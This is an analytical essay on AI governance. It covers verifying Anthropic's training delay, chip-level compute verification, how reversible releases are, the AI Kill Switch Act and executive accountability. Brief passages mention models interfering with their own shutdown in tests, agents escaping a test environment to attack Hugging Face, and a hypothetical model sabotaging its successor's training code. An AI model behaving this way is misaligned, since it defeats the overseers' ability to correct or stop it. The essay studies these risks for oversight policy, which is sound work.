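Anthropic provided a test case on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also said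 that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the company had delayed training. Outsiders did not see the original date in November and will not see when training starts. Anthropic alone also decides when its security is good enough.

There is some evidence of the delay beyond Amodei's word. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of October 26, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the company is unlikely to have invented the delay for the essay. Anthropic also says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. An evaluator could check at least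 a sample of these fixes, which would show that Anthropic did security work but not that it had stopped anything else.

The delay also doesn't cover all training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. An inspector would therefore have to tell one forbidden run from many permitted ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that in practice. In 29 days, the whole cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Just 5% of the chips could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in six weeks. These runs all use electricity in much the same way, so a power meter would show that the chips were busy but not whether they were training the next big model.

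Tech Trenches may be too pessimistic about who can see Anthropic's training schedule. METR's embedded evaluators have worked at Anthropic since October and could probably tell whether a very large run had begun. Anthropic could have made the delay much easier to verify by telling the evaluators the planned start date in advance, stating the size above which a run would break the promise, and asking them to confirm publicly every two weeks that no such run had started.

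Anthropic made a second promise of this kind in the same essay. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as exempt. A log of every job that used the model would help, but somebody would still have to review each job and judge its purpose, because research on making a model follow instructions, for example, can also make it more capable.

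### What the chips could record

Researchers have proposed making the hardware keep records that a company can't quietly edit. Many of their ideas build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, which works roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. A fingerprint is a short code that would change if the weights did.
2. The developer keeps the code, data and intermediate versions from each training run.
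3. An inspector reads the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and asks the developer to show which run each one came from.
4. The inspector repeats a short stretch of that run and checks that it produces the same weights, allowing for small rounding differences.

A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of a secret one. Inspectors can look for such fingerprints by checking a small sample of chips. If a secret run used 5% of the chips and left a fingerprint on each, an inspector who checked 60 chips at random would miss it only 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). This holds whether the company has 10,000 chips or a million, but the inspector needs a complete list of them, because a company with an undeclared data centre could pass every inspection.

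*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, describes six ways to verify such agreements. They are largely independent, so a cheat who defeated one might still be caught by another. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A group led by James Petrie proposed in 2025 to seal each chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that enforces agreed rules.

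Baker and colleagues found that little of this was ready for use, since developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Experts also need to spend a long time trying to forge any record that is supposed to resist forgery. Some Nvidia chips can already sign a statement that they are genuine and running approved firmware, but the statement doesn't show what model they are training. The approaches that rely on people need the least new hardware. Pachocki's and Kaplan's proposals of late 2026 don't depend on special hardware, since both start from measurements that companies make themselves.

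Inspectors can also learn less about a model from its training compute than they used to. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. A monitoring system that looked only for runs above that size would have missed most of a leading developer's releases that year. Inspectors could set a lower limit, but they would then have to examine many more runs, many of them harmless.

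Until better hardware exists, an evaluator checking a delay will mostly have to use the company's own records of which team ran which job on which chips. The company controls those records, so they are weak evidence if it is determined to hide a training run.

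## Which decisions can be undone

Evidence that a company hid a training run, or made an honest mistake about a model, may come out months later. By then, it is useful only if the company can still withdraw the model.

Developers can't find every danger before a release, so they all plan to correct some mistakes afterwards, which is reasonable for some decisions but reckless for others.

### From a closed trial to a stolen copy

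The table runs roughly from the easiest situation to reverse to the hardest.

| Situation | What the company can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A few chosen partners have access | Cut them off within hours | Whatever they have already made with the model |
| The public uses the model through the company's servers | Filter, limit or withdraw it for everyone | Dangerous answers that users have saved or passed on |
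| Customers have come to depend on it | The same, but at the price of breaking their services | Harm from the outage |
| Staff use it to build successor models | Stop using it | Its contribution to later models, unless the company discards them |
| Anyone can download the weights | Publish a warning and a corrected version | Copies that people already have |
| Someone has stolen the weights | Improve security and warn governments | The thief's copy, which the company may not know about |

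Companies have sometimes withdrawn models quickly. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, point out that few other products depended on either model by then, and they worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once many products depend on it. Dependence grows after the release without any further decision, so a release that was easy to reverse in March may be hard to reverse by December.

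Internal use is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible because the public doesn't see it. Suppose model A helps to write the training code for model B for three months, and B then does the same for model C. If the company discovers after six months that A was introducing subtle errors, it can easily switch A off, but it also has to check or discard B and C. Each new generation makes this more expensive.

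Stolen weights are worse than published ones because only the thief benefits, whereas researchers and defenders can also use a model that anyone can download. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. When a company trains a model before its security is ready, someone there has made a decision that can have permanent consequences, even if the company never releases the model.

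### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why permanent decisions call for more caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. People who preserve the land can still build on it later, but building is permanent. Comparing average costs and benefits without accounting for this will favour building too often. If people would learn something by waiting, then waiting has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the gain from waiting over the best choice available without waiting.

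The same reasoning works for an AI release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings a gain of 10 if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and brings only harm. The harm is 20 if the company can withdraw the model and 200 if it can't. Testing the model first delays the release, which cuts the gain from 10 to 8.

| Choice | Expected value if the company can withdraw the model | Expected value if it can't |
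|---|---|---|
| Release now | 7 | −11 |
| Release only if it passes a perfect test | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Release only if it passes a test that misses half of dangerous models | 6.2 | −2.8 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

For an immediate and permanent release, the value is 90% of 10 minus 10% of 200, or −11. The weaker test still leaves a 5% chance that a dangerous model gets out, so the value is 90% of 8 minus 5% of 200, or −2.8.

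By the OECD's definition, a perfect test is worth only 0.2 to a company that can withdraw its model, because it could get 7 by releasing at once. The same test is worth 7.2 to a company that can't withdraw its model, because without a test that company should not release at all. On these numbers, a company that can withdraw its model should test first only if the test catches more than 90% of dangerous models. Otherwise it does better to release and watch closely. For a permanent release, a test must catch at least 64% to justify going ahead. The weaker test meets neither threshold. Irreversible decisions therefore need stronger evidence beforehand, and a test result that is good enough for a release on the company's servers may not be good enough for publishing the weights.

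A model that customers depend on falls between the two columns. If withdrawing it would take weeks and the harm would be 36 instead of 20, the weaker test and immediate release are equally good, at 5.4 each. Above 36, the weaker test is better than immediate release, and above 90, immediate release does more harm than good on average. A company should therefore estimate how hard a model will be to withdraw both on launch day and a year later, when it may be part of hospital software.

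Nobody knows the real probabilities. The OECD also stresses that delay is worthless if nobody can learn anything from it. In the example, a company that waits without testing and then publishes the weights ends up at −12.8, which is worse than publishing them immediately.

### Learning by releasing

AI developers can reasonably object to this argument because they learn much of what they know from users. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's original case, information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. With AI, the information often depends on releasing the model, because people then find new ways to misuse it or make it more capable. O'Brien and colleagues give this as a reason why testing before release will never catch everything.

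Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and as time passes. Expansion is irreversible, and waiting postpones the benefits. A regulator wants to steer the company without knowing how much it has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which means capping how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as new information arrives. Under slightly narrower conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, so it avoids the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

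The proof assumes that the company and society agree on which outcomes are good, although the company may bear less of the harm or receive more of the gain. It also assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has expanded and enforce the cap, which would be difficult for research inside a company.

However, the result supports a practical compromise of learning from use while it is still possible to stop. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first run the model on its own servers for a few months. Suppose this trial causes the same delay as the tests and always reveals a danger, but does harm worth 5 when there is one. Its expected value is then 6.7, far better than the −2.8 from the weaker test. A real trial would miss some dangers because users of a hosted model can't retrain it to remove its safeguards, so the developer would also have to let some testers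 do that.

### Open weights

OpenAI made a permanent decision in August 2025 when it published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. A year later, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). If OpenAI discovered a serious danger in the model, it could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it. OpenAI also can't see what people do with their copies. A developer can publish filters and monitoring tools alongside a model, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

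OpenAI examined the model before releasing it. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. But open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so anyone looking for this kind of help could already have downloaded a model that offered it.

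The best argument for many open releases is that publishing a model adds little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. In the example, the harm might then be closer to 20 than to 200. But a developer can use the same argument for a model slightly more capable than anything already public, and the next developer can use it again. A series of small, defensible steps could end with the publication of a model that nobody would have published in one step. A developer relying on this argument should therefore also compare its model with what was available a year or two earlier.

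Open weights have considerable benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists research on how models work inside, use with sensitive data that can't leave the premises, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. Defenders can also run a model on their own systems to look for security holes. Some users value the permanence of open weights, since nobody can take the model away from them.

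Tse and colleagues work for the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. They reviewed the usual stages of risk management and identified the measures that fail once the weights are public because they require a developer to control access, monitor use or withdraw the model. They conclude that the warning levels in pre-release tests should be more cautious for open models, which agrees with the arithmetic above. They also note that running and modifying the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

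Z.AI has a commercial interest in open releases being acceptable, which makes its support for stricter tests more persuasive.

### What a promise to withdraw a model must contain

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers prepare "deployment corrections" for models that stay on a company's servers, borrowing the idea from how computer security teams respond to attacks. A company can block particular users, limit how much anyone uses the model, remove a feature, forbid a risky use, or shut the model down. The smaller measures matter because a company whose only option is a complete shutdown will probably wait too long to act.

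"We will withdraw the model if it proves dangerous" is not much of a promise. A useful one has six parts:

- It needs a trigger that staff can recognise when it happens, such as evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen.
- Someone on duty must have the authority to act. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. The chief executive is asleep, so the leader of the security team orders the shutdown under a plan agreed in advance.
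- The company must have the technical means, including something for essential customers to fall back on. An older model may not do, because it could have the same fault.
- Staff must rehearse. A switch that nobody has tried may not work, and a drill can also show that a hospital's backup system doesn't.
- There must be a deadline in hours, or the company can keep its promise by investigating for a month.
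- Users need notice, and customers whose services affect people's safety should hear first. Their contracts should also allow the company to withdraw a model without long notice, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't delay it.

Rehearsals would also give outsiders some evidence. A company could report that on a certain date it moved 1% of its users to an older model in 40 minutes, and an embedded evaluator could confirm this.

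Company practice covers the first part best. Most of the safety frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting deployment, but the elements METR looked for did not include a rehearsed withdrawal plan with a deadline and notice to users. Companies may have such plans internally, and they do use some of the tools. O'Brien and colleagues mention that OpenAI once blocked access from Italy and took an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text offline.

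More recently, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Both decisions may have been costly, but holding a model back is easier than withdrawing one that customers have built into their products. Customers can move to a competitor during an outage and may not come back. A company that withdraws a model on weak evidence may lose business for nothing, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6 Astra immediately if it could not guarantee the model's safety. No developer could guarantee the safety of any frontier model, so this would be a poor trigger for withdrawal, and companies need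 to choose a better one before they face such pressure.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Tribune also quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who asked Amodei on the same day to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models "now and in the future". Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also tell the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that closely matches the wording of the 2023 paper. The framework's steps would range from slowing a model down to moving customers to an earlier version.

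The duties would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to act, and the order would work like this:

1. The secretary consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has happened. Examples are a model sabotaging a shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage.
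2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and records, tells users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department checks this through an audit, remote data or an inspection, and the secretary reports to Congress.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

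Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but it is only about a seventh of daily revenue for one with $50 billion. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Moran introduce AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026) quotes Lieu saying that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". Researchers have reported tests in which models interfered with their own shutdown. The bill would require a company to maintain the ability to shut down a model, but it doesn't require drills, and its only deadline for obeying an order is "as soon as practicable".

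The House bill may also not cover the incident that its supporters cite. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), lawmakers pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. But the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that a test stops being one when the agents escape into someone else's computers. It would be better to state this in the bill.

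Open weights are a larger gap. The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, which may not include a developer that only publishes weights. If it did, the developer could not comply, because it has no way to stop a model running on other people's machines. The department would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions each year, but this could only put pressure on developers not to publish, since no one can recall a model once it is published.

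TechRepublic warns that an ordered shutdown would disrupt businesses that rely on the model. The bill partly addresses this by having the department consider gradual measures, backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. A more serious objection is that a secretary could use the power against a company for political reasons. The company would first appeal to the same official who gave the order, and a court might take weeks to decide while customers left. A hearing before a judge within a few days of the order would reduce this danger without delaying an emergency shutdown.

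The secretary could give orders only after an incident, when the damage may already be permanent. A competing House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Acting earlier makes more sense when harm is irreversible, but the official would have to act on a prediction, which is easier to get wrong or abuse. Neither bill has become law.

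### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Amodei's waiting periods deal with internal use. He wants a legally required period of initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could make much longer. Anthropic describes its own 14-day period as an experiment that it may extend.

The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes them 20% faster. If they have to use the old one for another 14 days, they lose a fifth of two weeks' work, which is less than three days.

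*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect of a waiting period, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, reports broadly similar results for other milestones.

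| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60- to 90-day estimate also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The two analyses agree partly because they use the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. But both estimates are far short of the "extra year or two" that, as Gould and Bostock point out, Amodei had hoped to gain from slowing down.

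The wait may be more useful as time for testing. Fourteen days include about ten working days, half of the 20 that are often necessary according to the evaluators' voluntary standard. Sixty days include more than 40 working days. However, as Anthropic has worded its promise, the wait ends after 14 days whatever the evaluators have found, although the company could still hold the model back for other reasons. The wait would be a better safeguard if 14 days were the minimum and the company could not start until outside evaluators had reported.

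That would require somebody to judge whether the report was good enough. Lifland thinks such contested judgments are unavoidable for now because the science of assessing risk is immature. The advantage of a fixed number of days is that people only have to judge when training ended, what counts as a new frontier model and which research is exempt.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the approach is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that only six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

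Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic has withdrawn its old promise to pause, and his statement includes no trigger or deadline. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, but he still sees some value in the 14-day trial as practice. If Anthropic found that its researchers lost less during the trial than they had feared, other companies would find it harder to call a longer wait impractical. Anthropic would have to publish what its researchers lost and what it learned, which it could do without revealing anything about how the model works.

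## Who answers when a promise is broken

Suppose Anthropic's researchers use a new model to improve its successor on day ten of the company's promised 14-day wait. Anthropic has broken its promise, but it isn't obvious who should answer for that. The researchers may have thought the model was too minor an update to count, their manager may have thought the work was exempt, and Amodei, who made the promise, may have heard nothing about it.

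### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. A large AI company has the same difficulty. In this invented release, a company has promised that its filters check every exchange for help with biological weapons:

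1. The filter team tests the filters on the public app, where they work.
2. The platform team adds a setting that turns the filters off, because the company's own testers need it.
3. The operations team creates accounts for contractors by copying the testers' settings.
4. The risk team writes that the filters cover all users, and cites the filter team's tests.
5. The chief executive reads this assessment and approves the release.

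The company breaks its promise on the first day, although nobody lied and each team did a reasonable job of its own part.

In such cases, Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they had a good excuse, such as reasonable ignorance. He rejected two common alternatives. Holding the person at the top responsible for everything can mean blaming someone who couldn't have known and excusing people who did. Blaming the whole organisation ignores the difference between the person who wrote the false sentence and the person who never saw it.

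In the example, almost everybody can claim that checking the filters was somebody else's job. The company could have removed that excuse in advance by making one person responsible for confirming, before the release, that every route to the model had working filters. That person could delegate the checking but would still be responsible for it. The check might have prevented the failure, which is a better reason to name someone than having a person to blame afterwards.

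### Four roles in a release

When a company calls someone "responsible" for safety, it may mean that the person does the work, makes the decision, can stop it, or is penalized if it goes wrong. Different people can hold these roles, but anyone penalized for a decision must have been able to influence it, or they are a scapegoat. The person who makes the decision must also face consequences if it goes wrong, because otherwise only conscience and reputation restrain them.

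| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work of judging risk | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group and the teams that report to it | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers |
| Decides on a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone he designates | Launch Review forum |
| Can stop it | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust through the directors it elects, or by refusing approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Not clear to outsiders |
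| Pays if the company breaks its framework | The company | The company | The company |

Anthropic gives the most detail. Under its July 2026 policy, the same two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, judge the risk and approve the release. The policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. The board and the trust normally receive the report after these two have approved it.

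The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides what it means in unclear cases and receives reports that someone has broken it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this post to Jared Kaplan. If he still holds it, both people who approve releases are cofounders, and each has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders have committed to donating 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year, which will assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

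OpenAI separates the two jobs a little more. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the final decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates. This at least lets somebody later compare the recommendation with the decision, though the group's members work for the person who can overrule them.

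It can also be hard to find out who held a post at the time of a failure. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team had left the role weeks earlier without a public announcement. OpenAI said it had moved safety governance to the advisory group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Rotation is a reasonable way to bring in new views, but a model can cause harm two years after its release, so the company should publish who held each post and when.

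Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but it doesn't name any office. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reasonably calls this section thin. Google has published more detail elsewhere. Its update on responsible AI (Google, 2026) reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* also names the two co-chairs of an internal review council, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King. An outsider would still need to know who sits on the forum and whether either council can overrule it.

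### Who can say no

A board or trust can have the legal power to stop a release but find it very hard to use. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the episode didn't test a safety decision, but it showed directors at other companies that if they used such a power, they might be reversed and lose their seats.

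Anthropic's trust has the power to appoint four of the seven directors, but it can't dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trustees can refuse approval themselves only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, because the policy then requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. In any other case, to stop a release against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade or replace their four directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss him. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to decide such questions.

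The trustees' position isn't secure either. All seven cofounders and a majority of the voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR (in the story reposted by HeadTopics) that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in Anthropic's equity, so a long delay could cost many of them a lot of money. They might support the trustees anyway, since many joined because of the company's mission, but the trustees couldn't be sure of that.

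OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power, under the 2025 memorandum with California, to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which makes him less dependent on the business than most of his fellow directors. On paper, this is the best power to stop a release at any of the three companies, because a state official is a party to the agreement and the committee can act without replacing anyone first.

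The White House accord also relies on a board committee, but The National Law Review notes that it doesn't specify how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee that read an alarming report and asked management to look into it could claim to have done its job. A better rule would require the committee either to stop the release or to record each director's vote and the committee's reasons for allowing it.

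Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so the public can't take the directors to court over a duty meant to benefit it. Experts told the Associated Press, in the article on Boston 25 News, that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

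### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its internal governance practices, but the developer doesn't have to name an officer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying in the United States and doesn't name a person. In the EU, it makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible, and that company's directors oversee the risks. The directors' names are on Ireland's public register, but it seems unlikely that they could stop a training run in the United States.

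The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel to ensure compliance. The final law instead follows California's wording on internal governance.

The EU code is the most specific. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for severe risks in four areas: oversight, management, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. The senior manager in charge of monitoring can't also run research or product development. This addresses the overlap in Anthropic's policy, where one officer helps make release decisions and also interprets and polices the rules.

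None of these rules includes a personal penalty for the people it names, whereas two older laws on finance do.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Penalty for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | None stated |
| White House accord | The companies, through internal teams and board committees | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE | The developer | None under their penalty clauses |
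| EU code and AI Act | The company, with roles for managers | None; fines fall on the company |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK) | Each approved senior manager | Fines and bans; up to seven years in prison for recklessly causing a bank to fail |

There are some exceptions under general law. An executive who deceives investors can face personal charges anywhere listed in this table. The Federal Trade Commission can also name an individual in an order. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, the Commission required the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at certain companies he might run in future. A similar order could still apply to an AI executive who moved to another developer.

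### Two regimes that make individuals answer

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report, stating that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Executives who can't check everything themselves often make their subordinates sign similar statements first. In the filter example, the operations team would have had to certify that the contractors' accounts had filters, which might have prompted someone to check.

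Anthropic's executives now have to sign these certificates because the company listed its shares in November 2026. The certificates don't cover its Risk Reports, but if Anthropic repeats a material claim about its safeguards in an annual report, Amodei will be certifying that claim too. OpenAI, which hasn't listed its shares, has no such duty.

Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley have had mixed results. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found in 2007 that share prices hardly reacted when large companies' executives first certified their accounts, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Beverly Hirtle found in 2006 that banks' shares did rise, especially at banks that outsiders found hard to assess. AI developers are more like those hard-to-assess banks than like ordinary companies.

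The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required executives to certify their companies' financial reports. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that managers manipulated their accounts less after the act but changed real business decisions more to reach earnings targets, for example by cutting research. These changes followed the whole act and much tougher public scrutiny, so we can't attribute them to certification alone. An AI executive who had to certify test results might similarly stop running the tests most likely to produce bad results.

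Prosecutors have also found it hard to prove what a chief executive knew. In 2003 they charged Richard Scrushy, head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, in the first big test of the certification rule. Several of his finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016, relies less on what a manager knew. It works like this:

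1. A bank gives each important function to a named senior manager, whom the regulators must approve.
2. The manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing that no function lacks an owner.
3. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators look up who was responsible for that area.
4. They can fine or ban the manager if they show that he or she didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

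Parliament originally planned to make managers prove their own innocence at the fourth step, but dropped the idea before it took effect. The bank may not pay the manager's fine or insure against it.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready to run the new system. An AI executive who accepts a team's assurance that the filters work everywhere fails in much the same way.

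The authority's own evaluation of the regime in 2020 found that a large majority of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on behaviour, but firms have a clear incentive to tell their regulator this. Better evidence that liability changes conduct comes from nineteenth-century New England, where some states changed their marriage laws to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found that banks run by men who married after the change, and so had less to lose, took more risk and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Small local banks differ greatly from AI companies, but few other studies isolate the effect of personal liability so well.

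Critics of personal liability expect companies to scapegoat someone expendable. Abarca's case gives them some support, because the regulators fined no other TSB executive, though they also fined the bank £48.65 million. The British rules reduce this risk by defining the roles in advance and requiring approval of the people who hold them. An AI law could do the same by assigning the duty to whoever controls releases, which at OpenAI would mean Altman or the person he designates.

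Personal penalties may make executives too cautious. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter found in 2010 that American companies took fewer risks after Sarbanes-Oxley than British and Canadian ones, and spent less on research and investment. The study measures the effect of the whole act, not of its personal penalties alone. An AI executive who fears punishment might hold back a useful medical model or require needless paperwork for every decision. Such caution would be a loss when the company could withdraw the model later. It is worth more for permanent decisions, such as publishing weights, so lawmakers could limit personal penalties to those.

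Nobody may ever learn which of many decisions made a model dangerous. The British regime for bank managers partly avoids this because regulators don't have to show that a manager caused the harm, only that the bank broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. But that requires agreement on what reasonable steps are. Banks have had decades to work this out, while AI developers are still arguing about how to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

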